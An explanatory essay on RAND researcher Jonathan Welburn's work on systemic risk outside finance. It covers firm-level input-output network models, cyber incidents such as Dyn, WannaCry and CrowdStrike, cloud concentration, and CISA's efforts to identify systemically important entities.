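# Jonathan Welburn's RAND work on systemic risk across the broad economy

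## What Welburn means by systemic risk outside finance

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one part of a system spreads and damages the whole. Economists and regulators have mostly used the term for banks, which can pass losses to one another because they lend to one another. Jonathan Welburn, a senior researcher at the nonprofit research institute RAND, applies it to the rest of the economy. According to RAND, his subjects include trade networks between firms, the economic damage from large cyberattacks and, most recently, economic stability as AI spreads.

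### The definition that came out of the 2008 crisis

Banks owed one another large sums going into the 2008 crisis, so the collapse of one endangered its creditors and, in turn, their creditors. Economists call this contagion. The reforms that followed focused on the institutions most likely to cause it. The G20 group of large economies pushed for a Financial Stability Board (FSB), which began work in 2009 and publishes a yearly list of global systemically important banks. The 2019 list had 30 banks (The Japan Times, 2020). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Regulation*, the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States created a council of regulators that can designate nonbank financial firms as systemically important.

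G20 leaders had asked in April 2009 for guidance on how to recognise such institutions. By October, staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the FSB had produced *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). The guidance defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that arises from an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, meaning the production of goods and services.

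Under this definition, a shock from outside the financial system counts only if it disrupts financial services. A fall in asset prices that leaves people poorer and spending less does not count, however bad the effect on the economy, unless it also disrupts a financial service, for example by weakening banks so that they cut lending. The staff proposed three criteria for judging how much an institution matters: size, substitutability (whether others could provide the same service if it failed) and interconnectedness.

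All of those criteria can apply to companies other than banks. So can the staff's reason for public concern, which is that an institution manages its own risk and return and has little incentive to consider the harm its failure would do to others. The same is true of a payroll company or a cloud provider. In effect, Welburn keeps this reasoning but drops the condition that the damage must spread through the financial system.

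### Too interconnected to fail

Welburn, Grana and colleagues (2020), in *Systemic Risk in the Broad Economy*, describe systemic risk as "the risk of market collapse resulting from firm-level risks". Welburn and Strong (2021), in *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts*, call it a result of risks spreading across interdependent systems. Market collapse is a much stricter condition than the spread of risks, but both definitions describe local failures that cause damage elsewhere, and neither mentions financial services.

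The RAND team's historical example is Chrysler. When the US government supported the country's three big carmakers in 2008, the worry was partly about shared suppliers: as The Japan Times retells the case, 54 per cent of Chrysler's suppliers also supplied Ford and 66 per cent supplied General Motors. If Chrysler had collapsed and taken enough of them with it, the other two could have run out of parts. No bank has to fail for that to happen. Because the rescue went ahead, though, nobody observed the cascade, and the example remains a plausible story about what the government prevented. Austria offers an estimate. Researchers there attributed 55 per cent of the systemic risk on their 2018 list to companies outside finance, and reckoned that the default of one such company would affect 39 per cent of the economy. ("Affect" is a good deal weaker than "destroy".)

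The phrase "too interconnected to fail" also comes from the argument about banks. In an opinion article for The Wall Street Journal, *Too Interconnected to Fail* (2020), Welburn and the RAND economist Aaron Strong applied it to technology and telecommunications. Their main example is Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power to millions of customers, including Verizon, BP, Facebook and several US government departments. A customer that moves to AWS avoids many small risks, such as a fire in a data centre or an attack on its own website, but takes on one large risk that it shares with every other customer.

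Welburn and Strong compare this with the collateralised debt obligations of the 2000s, packages of household loans that looked safer than the loans inside them until the loans went bad together. Both involve fewer small losses and a rare enormous one, but the comparison fits the cause less well. The loans in a package already depended on the same housing market, and the packaging hid that. An oil company and a social network have little in common until they choose the same host, so the pooling creates the link. If anything, this difference strengthens Welburn and Strong's point. It also suggests a remedy that the holders of bad mortgages did not have, since customers can spread themselves over several hosts.

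In *Systemic cyber risks*, a talk for Columbia University and the New York Fed in December 2020, Welburn used an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling to explain why so few people had looked outside finance. In his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Schelling wrote, "There is a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable." (SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces much of the foreword.) A contingency that nobody has considered looks strange and therefore improbable, so nobody considers it. Welburn argued similarly that researchers and officials went on studying banks because they had lived through a banking crisis.

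Schelling persuasively explains how a danger escapes notice, but he gives no reason to think that any particular neglected danger is likely. People can therefore quote him in support of whatever catastrophe worries them. He was aware of this difficulty. He wanted planners to allow for a wide range of contingencies, but conceded that the planners who matter are very busy.

### Cascading, common cause and independent failures

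Welburn and Strong's 2021 paper is about cyber incidents, and it divides the failures that can follow one into cascading, common cause and independent.

A cascading failure spreads from one firm to others that depend on it, through supply chains or computer networks. Welburn illustrates it with the 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that provided domain-name services, which translate web addresses into the numerical addresses of machines. Attackers flooded Dyn with traffic. For several hours, Netflix, PayPal, the BBC and many other customers were offline because users' computers could not look up their addresses, although nobody had broken into the customers' own systems.

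In a common cause failure, many firms fail together because they share a weakness, such as a software flaw. Welburn's example is WannaCry, the ransomware that struck computers around the world in May 2017. A hospital and a telephone company with no dealings with each other could both lose their files to it on the same day.

Welburn gives independent failures less attention. In his talk, he announced three types and then described two. In risk analysis, failures are usually called independent when one does not make another more likely, so a large number at once is a coincidence. It is a little odd to call such losses systemic if spread defines the term. They are perhaps best read as a baseline for comparison with the other two types. Insurers handle independent failures most easily, because losses among some policyholders don't make losses among the rest more likely.

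The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A customer of Dyn could have protected itself by using a second domain-name provider, and a government could have pressed for stronger defences at the few companies on which many others rely. Patching the customers' computers would not have helped. Patching does protect against WannaCry, whereas a second supplier is no help if it runs the same flawed software. The two kinds of failure also call for different information. A map of which firms buy from which will help to find the next Dyn, but finding the next WannaCry requires knowing what software everyone is running. Welburn and Strong's later quantitative model covers only cascading failures.

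Other researchers draw the line between common cause and cascade differently. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) gives WannaCry and NotPetya, a malware attack of June 2017, as examples of contagion because the malware spread through networks of connected devices and firms. *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk*, an EastWest Institute report, lists common vulnerabilities among the ways damage cascades, whereas Welburn and Strong treat common cause and cascade as alternatives.

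Critics of a clean split between common cause failures and cascades have a point, since WannaCry needed both a shared flaw and a connection to spread through. One workable test is whether a firm with sound machines would still have suffered. Dyn's customers did, whereas a firm without the flaw was safe from WannaCry, at least until one of its suppliers went down. NotPetya shows how that second stage can happen. It damaged the computer systems of large international companies and interrupted their business, and each interruption could delay deliveries to other firms. One event can therefore begin as a common cause failure and continue as a cascade, so a government that wants to limit the damage has to work on both.

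### What starts a shock and how it travels

Dyn and WannaCry were both cyberattacks, but their damage spread by different routes. Different causes can also lead to the same damage. A flood or a power cut could have taken Dyn offline, and its customers would have gone offline in the same way. Welburn therefore uses "shock" for any sudden, unexpected loss to a company, whatever the cause. His network model starts from the loss and traces it up to the company's suppliers and down to its customers.

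RAND has addressed the causes separately, in work that Welburn did not co-author. *A Typology of Economic Shocks and Applications for Macroeconomic Analysis* (Zhang, Giambertoni and colleagues, 2026) sorts 20 types of shock into five categories.

| Category | Types of shock |
|---|---|
| Demand-side | consumer confidence; investment; external demand; state and local government policy change; population shifts |
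| Supply-side | productivity; input prices; regulation; industry-specific shocks; labour supply |
| Environmental | pollution events; droughts and other ecological disruptions; natural disasters |
| Financial | credit supply; asset prices; banking crises |
| Policy-induced | monetary policy; fiscal policy; trade; health care policy |

The list includes neither "cyberattack" nor "pandemic", although the pandemic is one of two case studies. Zhang and colleagues describe the 2020 recession as a public health crisis that triggered many other types of shock, much as the financial crisis did in 2007–2009. They also count the unusual policy responses to both recessions as shocks. The same type of shock, such as a banking crisis, can therefore start one recession and occur partway through another as it spreads.

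The typology lists the kinds of shocks that might affect an economy, for people who study the economy as a whole. It does not trace how a loss spreads from company to company. An analyst could classify the Dyn attack as an industry-specific shock or a productivity shock, but couldn't tell from either category that the attack would take Netflix offline.

### Whether the wider term still sets priorities

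If a cloud outage, a carmaker's bankruptcy and a pandemic are all systemic risks, the term may come to mean little more than "large and bad", which wouldn't help a regulator with a limited budget set priorities. The lawyer James Scheuermann made a similar complaint about cyber risk in *Cyber Risks, Systemic Risks, and Cyber Insurance* (2018). He observed that writers on cyber insurance commonly treat cyber risks as systemic by nature, when only some of them are.

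A 2026 post by the investment adviser QuantStreet shows how quickly the list of systemic risks can grow. Its author quotes the 2009 definition and extends it to any event from outside finance that could seriously harm the real economy. A class of risk professionals then used the extended definition to list risks including climate change, credit, a conflict over Taiwan, overbuilding for AI, and satellite collisions.

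Policy bodies also often define systemic risk broadly. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes it in its primer *Systemic Cyber Risk* as the possibility that a single event might trigger widespread failures across organisations, sectors or nations. The United Nations' disaster-reduction office uses the term more broadly still, for harm that cascades through ecosystems, health, food supply and infrastructure. Welburn's usage falls between these and the 2009 text. It covers every sector, as the UN's does, but his models count only lost output as damage. This omits much that matters to disaster planners, especially deaths, but provides a single measure for comparing failures.

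This is the best reply to the complaint about priorities. Welburn's version depends on how far the harm spreads beyond the first victim, which economists can estimate, while QuantStreet's depends only on where an event comes from and how much harm it could do. The method in *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) is to suppose that one firm shuts down, follow the loss through its suppliers and customers until it settles, and add up the lost output across the economy. Subtracting the firm's own output leaves the loss that spread to others. If almost nothing is left, losing even a very large company would be painful but not systemic. Welburn and his colleagues rank US firms on a similar principle.

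The estimates do distinguish firms whose failure would spread widely from those whose failure would not. *Propagation of negative shocks across nation-wide firm networks*, a 2019 study, simulated the failure of 7,332 randomly chosen firms, one at a time. In 86.6 per cent of cases the economy lost less than a hundred-thousandth of a year's value added, and in 9.7 per cent it lost more than a tenth. The second figure cannot be right as a forecast, because firms close all the time and economies survive. The simulation lets no firm recover, so the damage can only grow. The gap between the two groups is more useful than the size of the loss, because it shows that most failures barely spread and a regulator can leave them alone.

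Testing firms one at a time, however, misses the extra damage that can result when a common cause makes several fail together. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (2026) reconstructs Ecuador's national supply network firm by firm and simulates shutting down firms in combination. Joint failures did up to 257 times as much damage as the total from the same failures occurring separately. Only 0.14 per cent of pairs showed more than a fourfold increase, but two firms that look harmless in a ranking could be one of those pairs.

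A more basic disagreement comes from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches over financial stability. In a paper on cyber incidents, the ESRB (2020) accepts that trouble spreading from one firm's operations to another's may affect a whole system. But it concludes from the evidence it had that an incident becomes a systemic event only when it also spreads through financial losses or a loss of confidence. The cyber cases in this section do not refute that. The Dyn incident was over within hours. The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, puts the combined cost of WannaCry and NotPetya at more than $10 billion, a large sum for the companies concerned but roughly a hundredth of one per cent of a year's world output. These cases show how damage can spread outside finance, but Welburn has to rely on models of the connections between firms to support the claim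 that it could spread far enough to shake a national economy.

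## Estimating how one firm's loss spreads through the economy

Welburn and colleagues published the main RAND model in January 2020, in *Systemic Risk in the Broad Economy*. To build it, they needed a list of which American companies buy from which, and no complete one existed. Statistics offices publish tables of what industries buy from each other, but a table with a single entry for retailing cannot show what would happen if Amazon alone had a disastrous year.

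### From company filings to a network

In The Wall Street Journal, Welburn and Strong described how the team worked around this problem. They downloaded the annual reports (Form 10-K) that public companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and extracted every customer or supplier that a company had listed because it represented more than 10 per cent of revenue. They then used statistical inference to estimate the links that the filings probably missed. Finally, they calibrated the likely connections to financial data. This usually means adjusting the estimated payments to match known totals, so that a company's sales to all its customers don't add up to more than its revenue.

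The 10 per cent rule reveals some links much better than others because the underlying accounting standard concerns large customers. A small chipmaker that sells a fifth of its output to Apple has to disclose this, so the link appears on the map. Amazon Web Services has roughly the opposite customer base, with millions of small customers and none large enough to disclose. The filings therefore probably reveal few of the links that make a cloud outage worrying, and the model has to infer the rest.

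### The input-output calculation

A map of links still needs a rule for how a loss moves along them. The standard rule comes from the economist Wassily Leontief, whose input-output model fits into one equation:

x = (I − A)⁻¹ d

Here d is final demand, or what households and other end users buy from each producer, and x is each producer's total output. The matrix A records how much each producer spends on every other producer's goods per dollar of its own output, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Everything a producer makes goes either to other producers (Ax) or to final buyers (d). This gives the accounting identity x = Ax + d, and solving it for x gives the formula.

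In a hypothetical economy of three firms, a retailer spends 20 cents per dollar of output on logistics and 10 cents on cloud services. The logistics firm spends 30 cents per dollar of output on cloud services, and the cloud firm buys nothing from the other two. Final demand for the retailer's output falls by $100 million.

| Loss in $ million | Initial fall | Retailer cuts orders | Logistics firm cuts orders | Total |
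|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 100 | – | – | 100 |
| Logistics firm | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| Cloud firm | – | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| All three | 100 | 30 | 6 | 136 |

The total of $136 million counts some losses twice, because the retailer's lost sales include the cost of the logistics and cloud services that it no longer buys. GDP counts only the value that each firm adds to its inputs. On that measure, the retailer loses $70 million, the logistics firm $14 million and the cloud firm $16 million, for a total of $100 million. In this simple model, the network determines how the loss is divided among firms, but it doesn't make the loss to GDP bigger than the original fall in demand.

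### The ranking and its puzzling scale

The RAND team applied a shock to each of the top 1,000 US firms in turn and ranked them by aggregate impact, the estimated loss to the whole economy. Amazon came first. Welburn showed the top 20 in his 2020 talk. Only two are banks (Bank of America and Citigroup), but another five are insurers (UnitedHealth, Prudential, Allstate, Progressive and Anthem), so finance, broadly defined, makes up about a third of the list. The others include Comcast, AT&T, Boeing, ExxonMobil and two drug distributors.

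A company's size partly explains its rank, because a shock of the same percentage costs a big firm more dollars than a small one. Other factors must matter too, since Walmart ranked below Amazon even though its revenue was more than twice Amazon's at the time.

The dollar amounts are harder to make sense of. Welburn described the ranking as measuring the damage to GDP from a shock equal to 1 per cent of a firm's revenue, but the chart's axis runs to $90 billion. Amazon's revenue in 2018 was about $233 billion, so its shock would be about $2.3 billion. For Amazon to reach even the middle of the axis, each dollar it lost would have to cost the economy about $19. In the three-firm example, a dollar of lost demand reduces output by $1.36, and even if every firm in an economy spent half its revenue on inputs from other firms, the reduction would be only $2.

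The two numbers are inconsistent, and nothing in the talk explains the discrepancy. The chart may show a much larger shock than the one Welburn described. If so, and if the shock was the same percentage for every firm, the ranking of the firms may well still be correct, because a linear model scales every loss by the same factor. But the dollar figures are not safe to quote as the cost of a 1 per cent loss.

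### When the supplier fails

Leontief's equation, as used above, traces a loss of demand back to suppliers, but a cloud outage spreads from a supplier to its customers. Entering the outage in the three-firm model as a fall in demand for cloud services would show no harm to the retailer or the logistics firm, because the cloud firm buys nothing from them, though in reality both might have to stop work.

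Tracing a failure forward to customers requires an assumption about how badly each customer needs the missing input. One possibility is that customers lose output in proportion to what they spent on it. If the cloud firm shuts down, the retailer then loses 10 per cent of its output directly and another 6 per cent through the logistics firm, which has lost 30 per cent of its own output and supplies inputs worth 20 cents of the retailer's dollar. The retailer's total loss is 16 per cent. At the other extreme, no firm can work without the cloud, and the retailer loses all its output. Records of who pays whom don't show which assumption is right.

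Researchers model the spread of losses in different ways. *Inequality in economic shock exposures across the global firm-level supply network* makes a customer's loss proportional to the failed supplier's share of its inputs. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* treats some inputs as essential. At the strictest setting, the essential supplier in the worst condition limits the output that depends on such inputs, although the customer can still produce something without them. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* uses a dynamic inoperability input-output model, which starts with the sectors an attack hits first and tracks the effects on others as those sectors recover. Unlike Leontief's equation, this model includes time, which matters a good deal for outages because a retailer may make up six lost hours by the weekend but can hardly make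 up six lost weeks.

In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2016) studied how disruption from Japan's 2011 earthquake spread between firms. The earthquake was useful for this purpose because it struck one region and no firm had chosen to be hit. They found disruption among the stricken firms' suppliers and customers, and among firms connected to them only indirectly. This supports the RAND team's decision to trace losses to both suppliers and customers, though it doesn't confirm the size of any loss on their list.

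### Cyber incidents and the global network

Welburn and Strong applied the method to cyberattacks in their 2021 paper. Analysts normally use input-output tables for whole sectors. Welburn and Strong extended them to estimate the aggregate loss from an incident at a single firm, and compared their model's results with a case in which the damages were already known. Few models of this kind are tested against known damages. Still, a good match for one attack wouldn't show how the model would perform on a larger attack against a firm with very different customers.

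Sector tables also contain averages, so an analyst who enters one firm's loss into such a table assumes that the firm buys and sells much as its industry does. That assumption may be adequate for a typical manufacturer, but it would have been a poor description of Dyn, whose importance came from its unusual list of customers.

A map of individual firms avoids this problem. In *The Global Economy at the Firm-Level*, Welburn, Strong and colleagues (2023) extended their map across borders, again combining data on customers and suppliers with inferred links where data were missing. They found that a shock to one firm can meaningfully affect aggregate output, that such firms are in a variety of sectors, and that the underlying risk varies by country.

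In an economy of a million equal firms, each with independent ups and downs of 10 per cent, nearly all the movements cancel out, and total output varies by about 0.01 per cent (10 per cent divided by the square root of a million). But if one firm has 5 per cent of the total influence on output, its 10 per cent ups and downs alone move total output by 0.5 per cent.

Welburn and Strong wrote *Estimating systemic importance with missing data in input-output graphs* (Geneson, Moon and colleagues, 2023) with three RAND colleagues. This mathematical paper defines a firm's "influence" as a score that rises with the number of firms that rely on it, and rises further if other firms rely on those customers. Google's PageRank scores websites by the same formula, with links in place of purchases. In one of the paper's examples, two firms buy only from each other, and four other firms split their purchases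 equally between those two. If labour makes up half of costs, the two central firms score a third each and the other four score a twelfth each.

### Customers who can switch

All of these calculations assume that firms follow fixed rules when buying inputs. In Leontief's model, a firm needs fixed quantities of each input. The model behind the influence score lets a firm buy less of an input when its price rises, but the firm always spends the same share of its sales on that input. Geneson and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. In practice, customers of a failed supplier look for another one.

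Other firms can sometimes make up for one firm's lost output, as in an example Lynn and Sheffi give in *Systemic Supply Chain Risk*. After Hurricane Katrina, floodwater closed the only US plant that made Folgers coffee, and Procter & Gamble, which owned the brand, couldn't make or distribute it for three weeks. The United States had no coffee shortage because other manufacturers filled the gap. When a fire in 2000 damaged a Philips plant in Albuquerque that supplied both Ericsson and Nokia, Ericsson ended up leaving the handset business while Nokia gained market share. A model with fixed links would count the losses of Procter & Gamble and Ericsson but miss their rivals' gains.

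A carmaker can't switch parts as quickly as a shopper can switch coffee brands, because it has to test and approve a new part first. In 2007 an earthquake closed a plant belonging to Riken, a Japanese supplier of piston rings that cost $1.50 each. Toyota, Nissan, Honda and the maker of Subaru cars all had to stop production because they bought from Riken. Five years later, an explosion in Germany hit a plant that made almost half the world's supply of a chemical used in fuel and brake lines. Carmakers avoided shutdowns only by changing designs and approving alternatives in a hurry.

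The assumption of fixed links is reasonable when switching suppliers takes longer than the disruption lasts and stocks run out before it ends. For coffee, the assumption fails almost at once. But a company that has built its systems on one cloud host will struggle to move them during an outage of a few hours, and it can't stockpile computing. Fixed-link models are most believable in cases like this. They are least believable for a long closure, because they keep adding up losses even as customers sign contracts with other suppliers.

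Letting firms switch suppliers or customers does not always reduce the damage. In *The Macroeconomics of Supply Chain Disruptions*, Acemoglu and Tahbaz-Salehi (2024) model firms that can form and cut these relationships. A small shock can cause a sudden large change in their model, because a firm may abandon a relationship altogether when it stops being worthwhile.

### Why a big shock is different from a small one

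At the sector level, the influence score equals a sector's share of sales, so an analyst could estimate the effect of a small shock from sales figures alone, without modeling the network. The network becomes useful when shocks are large, but a linear model is least reliable for those shocks.

Dew-Becker (2023) shows in *Tail Risk in Production Networks* that how far a shock spreads as it grows depends on whether producers can replace one input with another. When a producer has no substitute, the shortage passes through to its customers, and if the shock is large enough, it no longer matters how little the producer normally spends on the scarce input. In the three-firm example, a 1 per cent rise in the price of cloud services initially raises the retailer's costs by 0.16 per cent. If neither the retailer nor the logistics firm can replace cloud services, that figure approaches 0.3 per cent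 as the price climbs, because all the retailer's spending on inputs (30 cents of each dollar) comes to depend on cloud services.

Dew-Becker defines a sector's tail centrality as the effect on GDP of a large negative shock to that sector. In US data, the correlation between tail centrality and sales share is only about 60 per cent. Electricity, trucking, oil and legal services score among the highest. Restaurants are normally about as large a sector as electricity, but few other producers need them. Spending on food services and accommodation fell by 40 per cent, or $403 billion, between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, but Dew-Becker judges that shutting restaurants was not catastrophic for GDP. A large cut in electricity would do more damage. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) similarly find that allowing for non-linearity almost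 triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

This is a serious problem for the RAND team's ranking if it is based on shocks of 1 per cent, because it may then misjudge disasters even if it is right about bad quarters. The ranking can be partly defended because Dew-Becker's estimates are for whole sectors, not single firms. If one power company fails, its neighbours may have spare capacity, so the loss is not equivalent to losing electricity altogether. Deriving a firm's score from its sector's score therefore requires knowing how easily competitors could replace the firm.

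Dew-Becker's theory also gives some support to the worry about cloud computing. When producers adopt a new input that they can't replace, the economy can become less sensitive to small shocks but more exposed to a crash. The paper's example is semiconductors, which have brought large benefits but left almost every sector dependent on their supply. Welburn and Strong made a similar argument about AWS.

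### Links that nobody has observed

Geneson and colleagues also ask how wrong the influence scores could be when data are missing. If the data omit no more than a share δ of any firm's inputs, and labour's share of costs is α, the error in a firm's score is at most

(1 − α)(2δ − δ²) / (α(1 − δ))

The error therefore shrinks roughly in line with the missing share of inputs. With 5 per cent of inputs missing and labour at half of costs, the formula allows an error of up to about 0.10, on a scale where all firms' scores add up to 1. Typical errors should be far smaller, but in an economy of thousands of firms, hardly any would have a true score near 0.10. An agency deciding which companies to protect could not rely on the formula to guarantee their ranking.

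Missing firms are a worse problem for these estimates than missing links. Geneson and colleagues prove that the worst-case error does not shrink to zero as the share of missing firms does, because the other firms may depend on a single missing one. This matters in practice because the 10-K filings leave out private companies and most foreign ones. Even with excellent data on one firm's neighbourhood, the scores can be far off unless the network has a suitable structure, such as a chain whose stages are only weakly connected to one another.

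### What newer data add

Transaction records reduce guesswork. *Deciphering the global production network from cross-border firm transactions* (O'Clery, Radcliffe-Brown and colleagues, 2025) infers the key inputs for more than 1,200 products, using a billion cross-border transactions from 2021 to 2023 involving 20 million firms. It compares how often makers of a product buy something with how often firms in general buy it. In the paper's illustration, 80 per cent of washing-machine makers buy aluminium panels, against 25 per cent of all firms, a ratio of 3.2. For cardboard boxes the figures are 90 and 95 per cent, a ratio just under 1, so boxes do not count as a distinctive input.

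This could help with the problem of substitution, because it gives some idea of which purchases a maker needs for a particular product. It can't replace the RAND map, because the network connects products rather than companies, so it can't show which company's failure would stop production, and the data leave out domestic trade. No true list of inputs exists to check the results against, although O'Clery and colleagues found dense connections where hand-made maps of the battery and semiconductor supply chains suggest they should be. The comparison with firms in general also plays down whatever everybody buys. That makes sense for cardboard boxes, but it also plays down electricity, which is near the top of Dew-Becker's list.

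*Systemic Cyber Risk* (Baker and Lee, 2026), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses data on the kind of link that company filings tend to miss. The data come from two cyber-risk firms, Bitsight and CyberCube, and cover about 12,000 links between 121 service providers and some 800 financial institutions. Baker and Lee's index of cyber vulnerability multiplies measures of how active attackers are, how likely each firm is to suffer an incident, and how much that incident would harm the financial system. Technology providers have no direct score for harm, so Baker and Lee derive one from the institutions that depend on them. Microsoft accounts for more than half of the providers' part of the index, followed by Google, Cisco, Apple, SAP and Salesforce.

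Amazon, first on the RAND list, is not among those six. The two measures don't really conflict, because the RAND team assumed a loss and traced it through the whole economy, while Baker and Lee also estimate how likely an incident is and consider only harm to finance. Baker and Lee's links also show which institutions share a provider and so could suffer a common cause failure through its software. But the index measures harm through blocked payments and forced asset sales, so it doesn't estimate the output a hospital or carmaker would lose if the same software failed.

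## Deciding which firms and infrastructure matter most

Lost output is a poor guide to the importance of some of the things a government has to keep running. A county that can't count its votes, for example, loses almost no GDP. In 2019 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, published a list of 55 National Critical Functions, which include conducting elections, providing medical care, supplying water and generating electricity. By CISA's definition, disrupting any of them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. But the list doesn't include the organisations that the functions rely on, so CISA can't use it alone to decide whom to warn. Welburn and his RAND colleagues have worked on identifying those organisations and on how the functions depend on one another.

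### From functions to organisations

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to devise a cyber strategy, recommended in 2020 that Congress define "systemically important critical infrastructure" in law. Organisations with that status would get government support and accept extra security duties in return. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said the agency would start identifying these organisations whether or not Congress acted, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The organisations later became known as systemically important entities (SIEs).

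In *Identifying and Prioritizing Systemically Important Entities*, Bordeaux, Welburn and colleagues (2023) gave CISA's risk-management centre a method for first picking out the organisations whose failure could affect the National Critical Functions, and then ranking them by size and interconnectedness. The 2009 guidance for finance used both criteria as well as substitutability. RAND's *CrowdStrike Meltdown Highlights Systemic Risk* (2024), a newsletter item on Welburn's views, also describes systemically important entities as big, interconnected and hard to replace. Leaving substitutability out of the ranking matters because a large firm with three capable rivals may need less protection than a smaller one with none.

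The method builds on an earlier project about software. In *Identifying Critical IT Products and Services*, Romanosky, Bordeaux and colleagues (2022) combined several data sources to find the most critical vulnerabilities and applications at US internet addresses. They mapped the ownership and dependencies of the most widely referenced software libraries (packages of ready-made code) and identified the most interconnected IT and communications companies. They also worked out how to link the National Critical Functions to the companies whose software supports them. Bordeaux and colleagues extended this analysis from the firms that write software to the firms and federal agencies that install it, and such data could help identify future threats like WannaCry.

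Software libraries fit awkwardly into a list of organisations. Romanosky and Welburn (2022) point out in *Disclosure of Software Supply Chain Risks* that thousands of professional and volunteer contributors develop the components inside modern applications. A library maintained by three volunteers could run inside half the country's payroll systems and still have no revenue, head office or contact person for CISA.

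CISA defines an SIE more narrowly than RAND does. Its definition follows the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Building Resilience and Reducing Systemic Risk to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), which limits the term to entities "with primary responsibility for operating" the functions. The committee wanted CISA to designate these operators first and then consider how to involve their vendors. An airline therefore qualifies more easily than the company that makes its security software.

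### How the functions depend on one another

Prier, Strong and Welburn (2023) describe three kinds of dependence in *Interdependence Across the National Critical Functions*. A function may need another's output, as farming needs road transport. Two functions may share a location. If internet cables run through a sewer tunnel, for example, damage to the tunnel can cut off the internet, although neither service uses the other. Policy also ties some functions to government, as when states set election rules. The paper quantifies only the first kind, because payments between sectors leave a record of it.

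They matched the functions to sectors in standard input-output tables. Air transport has its own sector, electricity transmission and distribution share one, and operating government has no clear match. They then used a Ghosh model, which traces a loss forward from suppliers to customers, rather than a Leontief model, which traces it back from customers to suppliers. Suppose pipeline companies sell half their output to refiners, refiners sell 60 per cent of theirs to hauliers, and all other output goes to households. If the pipeline companies lose $1 of output, the refiners lose 50 cents and the hauliers 30 cents, for a total loss of $1.80.

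Prier and colleagues' actual estimate for pipelines is also about $1.80, the highest of any function. Capital markets come next, followed by radio and television broadcasting and then education. Distributing electricity ranks in the lower half.

This evidence does not justify protecting television stations before the grid. The multiplier measures the effect per dollar of output, so a very large function with a low multiplier can matter more than a small one with a high multiplier, as Prier and colleagues say. The Ghosh model also makes each customer's loss proportional to its spending on the missing input, which badly understates the harm from a blackout. Dew-Becker's estimates, by contrast, put electricity near the top.

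Four months before the paper appeared, the advisory committee told CISA that it was too early to measure risk across functions and that the agency should first learn how each function works. The electricity result lends some support to that advice.

Prier and colleagues' advice on substitutes is probably more useful to an official than their ranking. Wireless networks can replace landlines, and roads or pipelines can replace a closed railway, but only if the same event doesn't disable both. Prier and colleagues recommend keeping wireless and wireline networks independent in both location and operation, so that damage to one site can't disable a service and its backup.

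### What COVID-19 added

COVID-19 affected almost every National Critical Function through the people who work in it. Welburn co-wrote a 2022 RAND assessment of these effects, and Prier and colleagues built on it. They describe how a labour shock can impair many functions at once and then keep spreading. Lower wages reduce spending, public transport loses passengers and the fares it depends on, and falling tax income weakens local services such as schools and policing. As with NotPetya, a common cause failure turns into a cascade. The Ghosh model leaves out most of this cascade because it traces sales between sectors and uses pre-pandemic data.

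In his December 2020 talk, Welburn said that the RAND team had used similar models to estimate the pandemic's cost under different policies. He also warned that a long crisis could push corporate defaults to historic levels and cause some of the companies the team had ranked as systemically important to fail. Defaults never reached those levels, but governments and central banks spent enormous sums to keep companies from failing, so the outcome doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

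His point about computing has held up better. By late 2020 people were meeting on Zoom, working through Slack, ordering dinner on DoorDash and watching Disney+. Welburn noted that none of these services existed in 2008 and that all of them used Amazon's cloud. They had made the economy more dependent on Amazon's data centres, though he acknowledged that they had also made it more resilient to the virus.

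### Cloud services and pooled mortgages

A numerical example makes Welburn and Strong's comparison between cloud services and pooled mortgages easier to judge. If 1,000 firms run their own servers, and each fails independently on 1 per cent of days, about ten firms are offline on an average day, and hardly ever more than 25. If all 1,000 move to one host that fails on 0.1 per cent of days, the average falls to one firm a day, but every firm goes offline together about once every three years.

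In this example, the move benefits the economy unless a joint outage does more than ten times as much damage as the same outages would do separately. That could happen, because the firms that normally cover for one another would all be offline. Multiples that high occurred in the simulation of Ecuador's supply network, though they were rare among pairs of firms. VoxEU's *Systemic consequences of outsourcing to the cloud* is more pessimistic about banks' move to the cloud. It predicts stability in the short and medium term but a greater chance of catastrophe, and recommends regulating cloud providers as systemically important.

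The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025 supported part of the comparison. It disrupted social media, food delivery, financial and health services and transport, with effects in Britain, India and New Zealand (Howell 2025, *We Need to Talk About Cloud Resilience*). But the outage lasted only several hours, whereas many of the mortgage losses of 2008 were permanent and left lenders insolvent. To do as much damage as the 2008 crisis, an outage would probably have to last weeks or destroy customers' data.

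### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update to Falcon, its software for detecting cyberattacks. The update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft count reported in the Wilson Center's *Responding to the CrowdStrike Outage*. Raghavan and Schneier (2024) report in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* that airlines cancelled nearly 7,000 flights, and that emergency call systems, factories and courthouses went down.

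*Did Concentration Exacerbate the CrowdStrike Outage?* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) cites a cyber insurer's estimate that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion. The estimate leaves out smaller firms, public services and most of the world outside the United States. Even several times that sum would be small compared with a US economy of about $29 trillion a year.

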